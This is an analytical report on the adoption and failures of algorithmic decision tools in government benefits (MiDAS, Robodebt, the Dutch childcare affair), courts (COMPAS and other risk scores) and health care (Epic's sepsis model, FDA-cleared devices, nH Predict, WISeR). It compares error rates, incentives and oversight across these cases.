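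Newer lending models use machine learning, which can find more complicated patterns than a table of points can. Some use data that isn't in credit records to assess people with short credit histories. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan cite several studies in which better models or new data changed who could get credit. But these models also learn from loans that lenders chose to make, so they may predict very well for people who resemble past borrowers and still have little basis for judging people lenders have always refused.

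## Why did governments and courts adopt tools that made serious errors?

A lender loses money if it relies on a bad scorecard, but a benefits agency that wrongly accuses people of fraud can collect money from them, and they can't take their claims to another agency. Systems in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands harmed large numbers of people under these conditions. The Michigan and Australian systems used simple rules that a clerk could have applied with a calculator. Only the Dutch system used machine learning, and much of the damage there came from how officials enforced the law.

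### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. It cost $52 million, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*. Before MiDAS, staff decided whether a claimant had committed fraud. One contractor recommended automation partly because staff were reluctant to make fraud findings, which they thought were too punitive.

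The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020) describes how MiDAS compared the wages employers reported each quarter with the benefits claimants had received. If an employer didn't break the wages down by week, the system spread them equally over the quarter's 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight. Her employer reports $6,500 for the quarter. MiDAS turns this into $500 a week, so she appears to have hidden wages in all eight weeks she was out of work.

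The system then sent her a questionnaire. One question was whether she had intentionally provided false information. Another was a multiple-choice question, with eight answers, about why she believed she was entitled to benefits. If she chose "I needed the money", the software recorded intentional fraud, even if she had denied giving false information. It did the same if she did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post.

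Many people never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS searched six years of past claims, so it posted questionnaires to the online accounts of people who no longer received benefits and had no reason to log in. When letters came back undelivered, the agency did not mark the addresses as out of date.

Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, the agency demanded repayment with interest and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, and it could take the money from tax refunds and wages. It told Patti Jo Cahoo, who later sued, that she owed $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380.

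The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from an early review in which the state rejected 20,965 of 22,427 fraud findings, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The final rates were lower. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the state reversed 85% of 40,195 findings made by the computer and 44% of 22,589 that also involved an investigator. That is about 70% overall.

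The state concluded that in most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. Reviewers also overturned every finding that rested on a claimant's failure to reply. Those reversals showed that the agency had no proof of fraud, but they did not establish that the claimant was honest. In many of these cases, the state could reasonably have asked for the overpaid money back, but not for a fourfold penalty.

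Cases with an investigator were reversed less often, which suggests that human involvement helped, though those cases may have been different to begin with. Staff could also repeat the software's mistakes because they used the same decision rules. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that 72% of the reversals in cases with an investigator up to May 2017 involved wages averaged over a quarter.

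Even the share of decisions that were fully automatic is unclear. The state's final figures imply 64%, but the district court cites an agency estimate of about 14.8%. The two figures are probably based on different definitions of automation, since software could handle some stages of a case and staff others.

Claimants and their lawyers discovered the problem. By April 2015 more than 26,000 appeals were waiting for a judge, according to FOX 17 (2016), and that month a group of claimants sued. The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August, 22 months after the launch. In November, federal inspectors reported that the state had broken federal law, and state auditors published their own criticisms the following April.

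Individual cases took longer to correct. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015 and didn't admit its mistake until that September. He sued, and the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) that people in his position could seek damages from the state. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval of a $20 million settlement, more than ten years after MiDAS began. In a separate case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), a federal appeals court held two agency supervisors immune because no earlier ruling had clearly forbidden what they did.

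### Robodebt

Australia made the same arithmetic mistake on a national scale. In 2015 its Department of Human Services began searching automatically for people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. Staff had previously investigated selected cases by hand. The new scheme, later known as Robodebt, took a person's annual pay from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to prove that the reported figure was right or repay part of the benefit.

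Someone who worked for half the year and truthfully claimed benefits for the other half would seem to have hidden wages in every fortnight they claimed. The department also went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so people had to find payslips from jobs they had left years before.

Officials knew about the legal problem before the launch. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) recounts that the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the advice. The commission found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing that proposal.

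Australia had institutions that could have stopped Robodebt. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme and concluded that it was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation.

Tribunal members caught the error and repeatedly rejected the use of averaging, but the scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. An official who managed the department's appeals branch had not read a key ruling, The New Daily (2023) reports. She told the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into Robodebt, that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions made each year. A claimant could therefore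 win an appeal without changing how the department treated anyone else. By the definition of oversight used here, Australia detected the error and corrected it in some cases, but nobody used the power to stop the system.

That changed in September 2019, when the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. The government later cancelled all debts based wholly or partly on averaging and refunded what people had paid. It had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily. These totals don't show the error rate for individual debts, because the government cancelled the debts regardless of what each person owed.

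Robodebt also failed financially. The Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, a political party's summary, compares suggested savings of $1.5 billion with the Royal Commission's estimated net cost of $565 million. In June 2026 a judge approved another $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, and The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

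### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked later whether parents qualified. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to score applications for risk, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that reviewers received no explanation for a high score. The Dutch data protection regulator had found in 2020 that the authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

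A false alarm from such a model should lead to nothing worse than an unnecessary check on a family. But the authority could reclaim a whole year's benefit over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution, and some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Fraud investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents for using the same childminding agency, and they needed no algorithm to do this.

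We therefore can't blame the model's errors for everyone harmed in the affair. A perfectly accurate model would still have sent parents who had made small mistakes into a process that could ruin them. Correction was slow here too. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of one group of families in 2017, but it was December 2020 before a parliamentary inquiry reported and called the affair an unprecedented injustice. The government resigned the next month.

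### Risk scores before trial

Courts have used risk scores to help judges decide, after an arrest, whether the defendant can go home before trial. A score estimates the chance that the defendant will miss court or commit another crime. The tools range from short checklists to machine-learning models.

In 2011 Kentucky passed a law requiring judges to consider a defendant's risk score when setting bail. The tool was a points checklist, much like an early credit scorecard. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that judges changed how they set bail but released only slightly more people. Even that increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime by released defendants rose somewhat. Judges could overrule the score, which limited both the harm from its errors and the benefit from its accurate predictions.

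The accuracy of COMPAS, a commercial tool, has long been disputed. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) tested its predictions of whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would be arrested again within two years. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time. Groups of untrained people recruited online, who read a short description of each defendant, did about as well, and so did a formula that used only age and number of previous convictions. In *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison and found that people did worse than algorithms when, as in real courts, they didn't learn immediately whether each prediction was right.

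The other argument about COMPAS concerned race. ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* (2016) that among defendants who weren't arrested again, the tool had labelled Black people higher-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Its developer replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. Both claims can be true when the two groups are rearrested at different rates.

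Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of people labelled high-risk are arrested again, as are 10% of those labelled low-risk. In group A, 50 out of 100 people are arrested again, so the tool must label 80 people high-risk, including 32 of the 50 who are not arrested again. In group B, 20 out of 100 are arrested again, so it must label 20 high-risk, including 8 of the 80 who are not. A label means the same chance of rearrest in both groups, but among people who are not arrested again, the tool wrongly labels 64% high-risk in group A and 10% in group B. Recalculating the scores can't remove this conflict while the tool makes errors and the rearrest rates differ, so a court has to decide whether equal meaning of the labels or equal error rates matter more.

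*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, makes a stronger case for using algorithms. They trained a machine-learning model on New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013 and estimated that releasing defendants in order of predicted risk could cut jailing by up to 42% with no increase in crime, or crime by up to 25% with no increase in jailing. By "crime" they mainly meant failing to appear in court, the risk that New York judges were supposed to consider.

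As with refused borrowers, nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so Kleinberg and colleagues compared strict and lenient judges who had received similar cases. Their estimate still comes from simulating a court that follows the algorithm's ranking. Kentucky's experience suggests that a court might buy the tool and get few of the benefits because its judges don't follow it. But if the estimate is even roughly right, courts that rely only on judges are jailing many people unnecessarily, and delaying a good tool would also do harm.

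### Price, budgets, politics and law

Benefits agencies adopted these tools partly because they were cheap. Staff who asked every employer for weekly pay records could investigate only some of the mismatches in the data. Averaging income was a much worse method but cost almost nothing per case. The Australian Greens report that at its peak in 2017 Robodebt sent 20,000 debt notices a week.

This resembles new-market disruption, in which a crude product reaches customers who previously had none. The agency wanted more investigations than it could afford, and a crude tool let it run them. In Christensen's examples, though, the people who get the crude product are better off, as a teenager was with a cheap transistor radio instead of no radio. The people the agency investigated would have preferred that it run fewer investigations.

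Robodebt searched for overpayments, and much of MiDAS's purpose was to find fraud and collect penalties. A low price doesn't explain why the agencies looked mainly for errors in claimants' favor. If they had only wanted cheaper checks, they might have put as much effort into finding people they had underpaid.

Budget pressure helps to explain why governments adopted these tools. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. Auditors had found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years. Robodebt was one of 51 social services proposals in the 2015–16 budget. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the head of the Royal Commission on how far public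 servants would go "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings".

Errors could also bring in money. According to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a Michigan fund made up mostly of fines from fraud cases grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million. Legislators voted to use $10 million of it to balance the state budget. This is the negative share of harm described earlier, where the deployer gains from its mistakes. The money gave officials less financial reason to question a sudden rise in fraud findings, though it doesn't prove that they bought MiDAS to collect undeserved fines.

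The gain did not last, and in Australia it became a very large loss. But most of that loss came years after ministers approved the scheme, and a different government paid much of it. Liability can make an organisation careful only if the people who choose a system expect to answer for its errors while they are still in charge.

Political demand to find fraud also contributed to the tools' adoption. In 2013 Dutch television reported that gangs were bringing Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits, and members of parliament demanded tougher checks. Michigan's contractor saw the staff's leniency as a problem to correct.

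Michigan later removed fraud controls from the same system, MiDAS, during the Covid-19 pandemic, Bridge Michigan reports. State auditors found that the agency paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, including claims by people in prison, according to Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023). The price of running the software can't explain why the agency used it so strictly at first and so loosely later. The losses also show that simply turning off the checks doesn't solve the problem.

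Kentucky judges received the scores because the law required it, but legal mandates explain little about Michigan or Australia, where officials used methods that broke the law. No Australian statute required averaging, and in Michigan federal inspectors objected to the averaged wages and the lack of human judgement about intent.

Budget pressure and the demand to find fraud explain the benefits cases better than the tools' low cost alone. The two pressures reinforced each other, because ministers could present every additional fraud finding as a saving. Cheap tools let governments look for fraud and savings on a scale that staff could not have managed.

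Little of Christensen's theory applies beyond that. No entrant replaced an established competitor, because each agency was a monopoly and its suppliers sold to it rather than competing with it. Claimants who disliked the new product could not stay with the old one, because the agency had withdrawn it. MiDAS cost $52 million, so it was not a cheap product for an undemanding buyer, and it began deciding who had committed fraud without first succeeding at minor tasks.

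Agencies did adopt both MiDAS and Robodebt early. Michigan had no reliable evidence that MiDAS's rules could identify intent, and its questionnaires and appeals did not catch the errors in time. Robodebt began as a pilot, but counting how much debt the system raised could not reveal that the debts were false. The good-enough threshold explains both cases better than disruption does. The agencies could tolerate very high error rates because claimants bore most of the early harm, and many errors stayed hidden because claimants didn't know about them or couldn't challenge them.

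### Counting the systems that didn't become scandals

We can't use these cases to estimate how often government algorithms fail, because they are well known for having failed. Suppose governments use 1,000 such tools and 50 of them do serious harm. Journalists report on 40 of the 50 failures but only 19 of the 950 tools that work. Then 68% of the 59 stories are about failures, although only 5% of the tools failed. Researchers call this selection on the outcome. Christensen had the reverse problem, since he studied only technologies that had succeeded.

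The AI Incident Database has this limitation because it is designed to collect reports of harm. It is useful for learning how systems go wrong, but a growing number of entries could mean more failures, more systems in use or more reporting. We can't assume every unreported system works well, either. MiDAS accused people for many months before the public knew, and a tool that wrongly discourages people from applying might never lead to an appeal or a news story.

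Public registers should provide the missing figure for how many tools are in use. The Netherlands has a national algorithm register, and the British government publishes records of algorithmic tools used by its departments. The US federal inventory published in December 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses of AI. But these registers mostly describe what each tool is for and how it works, and few entries give a measured error rate or the outcome of appeals. Inventories limited to AI can also miss systems like those that caused the trouble in Michigan and Australia, because most definitions of AI don't cover dividing a number by 13 or 26.

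The Federation of American Scientists' memo *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) cites a finding that by 2024, 59% of state and local government employees worked for an agency that had made an AI application available. That figure includes tools for low-stakes office work, such as language models that draft emails, so it doesn't measure high-stakes use. The memo also says that AI now helps to determine food assistance, health coverage and disability payments for tens of millions of low-income Americans. Errors could affect any of these people, but the memo's figure doesn't measure how many they do affect.

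The memo's main criticism is that many state leaders plan how to introduce AI before asking whether they should use it at all. The memo advocates a policy and doesn't estimate how common this is. If the criticism is right, agencies are still failing to ask first whether to use a tool, which might have stopped Robodebt.

A recent Australian case gives some support to that concern. The employment department automatically cancelled some jobseekers' payments without considering their circumstances, according to Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on 'Robodebt 2.0'*. Parliament had changed the law to require such consideration, but the department took years to apply the change. Green Left is a campaigning newspaper, and its headline's comparison with Robodebt is loose, since this system stopped payments rather than creating false debts. However, the department paused the cancellations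 itself, and the Ombudsman then investigated and publicly criticised the department.

Some governments reject a tool after testing it. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, describes how Amsterdam built a machine-learning model to flag welfare applications for investigation. The city consulted outside experts and adjusted the model when it proved biased against some groups. In a 2023 pilot on real applications, the model showed new biases and did no better than caseworkers, so the city dropped it.

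## How did AI tools enter hospitals and health insurance?

Amsterdam could reject its welfare model because the city tested it before relying on it. In American medicine, whether a tool must be tested first depends largely on how it is introduced. A program that looks for tumours in a scan needs a licence, but hospitals have often used unlicensed warning systems that came with their record software, and insurers have often used unlicensed algorithms to judge how much care their members need.

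### A sepsis warning inside the record software

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are easy to mistake for other illnesses. In 2018 Epic, which makes medical records software for hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from data already in the record. Epic's software serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Hundreds of hospitals turned the model on.

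Epic introduced its sepsis model without clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. A 2016 law exempts software that advises clinicians if they can review the reasons for its advice. FDA guidance in 2022 put sepsis warnings outside the exemption, but by then hospitals had been using Epic's model for years.

In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of the stays. The researchers measured the model's area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. Epic's model had an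 AUC of 0.63, while its fact sheet gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all patients, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. In 1,000 hospital stays, it would raise alerts for 180 patients, about 23 with sepsis and 157 without, and miss another 47 who have sepsis.

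Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first (Healthcare IT News, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it would have missed even more cases. It also wouldn't have improved the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The point about tuning is fairer, though it leaves each hospital to find out whether the product works.

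The model performed poorly partly because Epic had trained it on cases that doctors billed as sepsis, and doctors don't bill for sepsis until they have recognised it. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said it was "essentially trying to predict what physicians are already doing", according to Tech Brew's *Disease-flagging medical algorithm performs substantially worse than reported* (2021). A later Michigan study supported this explanation, finding that the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. The model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and sicker patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

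*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) discusses another algorithm with a poor training target, which selected patients for extra care by predicting their health costs. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed. A hospital could have confirmed that the cost predictions were accurate without noticing this problem.

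Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. It was trained using a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals could adjust it to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. But when it was set to catch 60% of cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

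The test left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. At the Michigan hospital, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. If we count them as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there instead of 60%.

Local testing also matters for choosing the threshold. To catch 60% of cases, the Michigan hospital had to raise an alert at a score of 14, while the Emory hospitals in Georgia could wait for a score of 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients.

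By August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using the second version, six months before Wong and colleagues published the first outside test of it across several health systems. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version four years after the Michigan researchers had shown how poorly it performed.

A sepsis tool can do much better than Epic's first version. *Clinical Domain*, a guide to governing medical AI, describes a different system that Cleveland Clinic used across more than 760,000 patient visits. The system found 46% more sepsis cases than the clinic's older tools, with a tenth of the false alerts. The clinic first tested it on its own patients and kept monitoring it afterwards. These are the clinic's own results, and finding more cases doesn't prove that more patients survived.

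### Do hospitals check?

Most American hospitals now use predictive models, most commonly from the company that supplies their electronic health record system. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their health records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Eighty percent of the hospitals using predictive AI had models from their record supplier, according to *Are hospitals actually using AI?* in Becker's Hospital Review.

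Healthcare Dive reports that, in a study of 2,425 hospitals in the 2023 survey, 61% of those using predictive models had tested them for accuracy on local data and 44% had tested them for bias. For 2024, Becker's reports 82% for accuracy, 74% for bias, and 79% for monitoring after launch. Hospitals may have improved that much in a year, but the two analyses may also have counted partial testing differently. Even at the higher rate, about one in eight hospitals overall was using predictive AI it had not checked for accuracy.

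These surveys include models that predict billing problems or missed appointments, so they don't measure high-stakes use alone. They also don't distinguish a careful study of thousands of patients from a quick look at a few dozen.

Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals were more likely to test their models if they had higher margins, belonged to a larger system or had built the model themselves. A small rural hospital may get the same software as a university hospital but have no one on staff who can evaluate it. The study's researchers also suggested that some hospitals underestimate the possible harm or think they aren't required to test, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

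Less is known about oversight after launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system afterwards. This doesn't establish Yesil's conclusion that oversight ends when the software goes live, because researchers may not have described it, and 12 studies can't represent thousands of hospitals. The finding is also compatible with the 79% who say they monitor their models. Monitoring can mean that a technician tracks a model's average accuracy, and a nurse who notices that the model misses patients with kidney disease may still have nobody to tell.

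*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a hospital assistant whose developers combined clinicians' feedback with technical monitoring, fixed the problems they found and then measured again to see whether the fixes had worked. The paper reports that such governance remains rare in practice, although an earlier review had found 35 proposed frameworks for governing medical AI.

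### Devices that resemble earlier devices

Software that analyses medical images usually counts as a device in the United States, and its maker needs the FDA's permission to sell it. Most AI devices get this permission through a procedure called 510(k). The maker names a device already legally on the market, called the predicate, and shows that the new one has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must also show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Tests on stored scans are often enough, and the maker doesn't generally have to show that patients live longer or recover faster.

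Comparing a new device with an earlier one, called its predicate, avoids repeating expensive trials for small improvements, but small losses in performance can add up. In a hypothetical example, the first device finds 90% of fractures, and the FDA accepts a successor as equivalent if its detection rate is at most 2 percentage points lower. If every maker uses the latest device as its predicate, the fifth successor could find only 80% of fractures, even though each device passed. A reviewer can prevent this by checking earlier devices in the chain. The first AI device in a chain may also have a predicate that doesn't use AI.

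In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for evidence on every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start. Researchers had evaluated just three for their effect on outcomes such as death, illness or return to hospital.

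This is less serious than the title suggests, because software that sharpens an image or measures a heart chamber may not need a trial with deaths as the outcome, and a search by device name can miss relevant studies. But a device that changes who gets treated should have better evidence than its similarity to an older product. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, advises hospitals not to treat permission to sell a device as enough evidence that it is safe or suitable for their own patients.

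In a 2025 study in JAMA Health Forum, Tinglong Dai and colleagues examined 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of the devices accounted for 182 recalls, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that ordinary use soon exposed faults that earlier tests had missed. A recall can be a minor software correction, though, so these figures don't measure how many patients were harmed.

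Even a weak licence gives the regulator a list of devices and a way to order corrections. A hospital that stopped using Epic's first sepsis model had no such system for warning other hospitals that used it.

### Why radiologists are still in demand

Radiology accounts for about three-quarters of the AI devices the FDA has authorised. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five or ten years. Yet American hospitals were still struggling to fill radiology jobs in 2025. Deena Mousa reported that year in the magazine *Works in Progress* that training programmes offered a record 1,208 places and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015.

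Part of the explanation is that each device usually does one thing. A program that detects bleeding in the brain doesn't detect a tumour or a fractured skull in the same scan, and a radiologist has to look for all three. Radiologists also spend only 36% of their day reading scans, according to a study cited by Mousa. They spend the rest talking to doctors and patients, supervising scans and teaching. Demand for scans keeps growing too, and faster reading can add to it, because doctors order more scans when results come back sooner.

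In the housing example, the city saved money by replacing the caseworker. A hospital whose radiologist must still read and sign every scan pays for both the radiologist and the AI. If the software costs $5 a scan, it has to save $5 worth of the radiologist's time or prevent $5 of losses per scan, on average, to break even. Even a low price is hard to justify if the software saves no time and finds nothing the radiologist would have missed.

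The saving is larger where AI can replace a second reader. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, while in the United States one usually does. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to two readers or to a system in which AI sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. The AI system cut the reading workload by 44% and found 29% more cancers. There was no increase in cancers discovered between screenings, which would have been a sign that the system was missing them. This is strong evidence of benefit from a trial in which radiologists still read every scan.

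Radiology has also adopted software too early. The FDA approved a program that marked suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, began paying extra for its use a few years later. By 2012, American clinics were using such programs on 83% of mammograms. In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues compared mammograms from more than 300,000 women, read with and without the software, and found no improvement in accuracy. The software was expensive for the health system, but clinics could bill for it, which gave them a reason to keep using it. Radiologists could see its mistakes on individual scans, which probably limited the harm, but they could not tell from their own cases that it had no overall benefit.

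### nH Predict and the denial of care

An insurer's algorithm can affect treatment without a doctor using it. About half of the people on Medicare have chosen Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount for each member and the insurer keeps some of what it doesn't spend. The insurer usually requires prior authorisation for expensive care, meaning it must agree to pay before the patient is treated.

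nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital, by comparing the patient with records of similar people. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, acquired the tool when it bought the company naviHealth in 2020. In November 2023 families of former members sued, alleging that UnitedHealth had used nH Predict to deny care in breach of their insurance agreements.

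The plaintiffs allege that the tool overrode the judgement of patients' own doctors. The news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. The company denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson called it "a guide" for telling families and care providers what help a patient may need, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

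No court has decided who is right. In February 2025 a judge dismissed several of the claims but let the plaintiffs pursue the claim that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over at least some of the documents in six of seven disputed categories, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The documents may show how the tool works and whether UnitedHealth intended it to replace doctors' judgement, but HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) notes that the order doesn't decide the merits. In August the two sides were still arguing about damages and which defences UnitedHealth could raise, as *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows.

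Investigators have established more about denials than about the algorithm. In October 2024 a US Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealth's insurance arm had denied 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The rate rose after the company bought naviHealth, but that doesn't prove nH Predict caused the increase. The subcommittee also found that a group at the company had discussed using AI to predict which denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to correct bad decisions early, or to identify people it could wrongly refuse without consequence.

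The lawsuit's best-known figure is an alleged 90% error rate, based on the share of denials that patients got reversed. Government figures for Medicare Advantage are similarly high. A letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), cites reports by the health department's inspector general. Those reports put the share of denials overturned on appeal at 75% in 2018 and, for care after a hospital stay, at 95% in 2026.

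These reversal rates can overstate how often insurers wrongly deny requests, because few people appeal and those who do tend to have strong cases. Suppose 130 of an insurer's 1,000 denials are wrong, and ten patients appeal and nine win. The insurer loses 90% of appeals, although only 13% of its denials were wrong. The inspector general avoided this problem in a 2022 report by examining a sample of denials from 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed, and found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's rules. We don't know whether the rate is the same for decisions that involved nH Predict.

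In the same invented example, 121 patients who should have received care never get it. The insurer pays for the care of the nine who win their appeals, but it owed them that care anyway. Apart from the cost of handling appeals and the risk of a lawsuit or a fine, the insurer gains from its errors, much as Michigan did from false findings of fraud.

### Medicare's own trial

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs it, began testing the WISeR model in six states. Private contractors use AI to help review requests for certain services that CMS considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes for wounds. According to Particle.news' *Medicare to Test AI-Screened Prior Authorization in Six States Starting in 2026*, only a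 licensed clinician can refuse a request, and the review excludes emergencies.

CMS had a real problem to solve, because Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from about $250 million in 2019 to over $10 billion in 2024, and some of that treatment did not help patients. But CMS ties the contractors' pay to the savings they produce, and the digital rights group EFF obtained records showing that poor quality scores reduce a contractor's payment by only 5–10%. If a contractor would earn $1 million from careful reviews and $1.3 million from overly strict ones, the strict reviews would still bring in $1.17 million after a 10% penalty.

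According to the records EFF obtained, two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more requests than it approved, and CMS made it submit a plan to correct its work. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites early figures from one state, where contractors approved 84% of requests once physicians had reviewed the initial refusals. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly approved more than 92% of requests in 2024.

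A lower approval rate doesn't prove that WISeR makes more mistakes, because CMS chose services that it thought doctors were overusing, and doctors were still learning what paperwork to send. Independent clinicians would have to review a random sample of approvals and refusals to find the error rate. By June 2026 CMS had not published comprehensive data on the trial, according to the lawmakers' letter.

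The delays are easier to document. Sen. Cantwell's office published figures from the University of Washington's medical system showing that urgent approvals took one day before WISeR and 15 to 20 days under it. One contractor's chief medical officer says most requests his company approves get an answer the same day. Both statements may be true, since the contractors work in different states and his claim doesn't cover the other requests.

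Doctors whose requests are denied can ask for another review, or treat the patient anyway and appeal when Medicare refuses to pay. The second option protects patients whose hospitals can afford the risk of not being paid. Congress may also end the trial, because a finding by its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, has made repeal possible.

### Who pays, who can see, and who had to prove it

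| Tool | Outside proof required before use | Who bears the errors | Who is placed to notice them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's sepsis model | None | Patients, plus the hospital through wasted staff time and possible lawsuits | A hospital that compares alerts with later diagnoses |
| Cleared radiology device | Usually equivalence to an earlier device | Patients, radiologists and hospitals | The radiologist reading the same scan |
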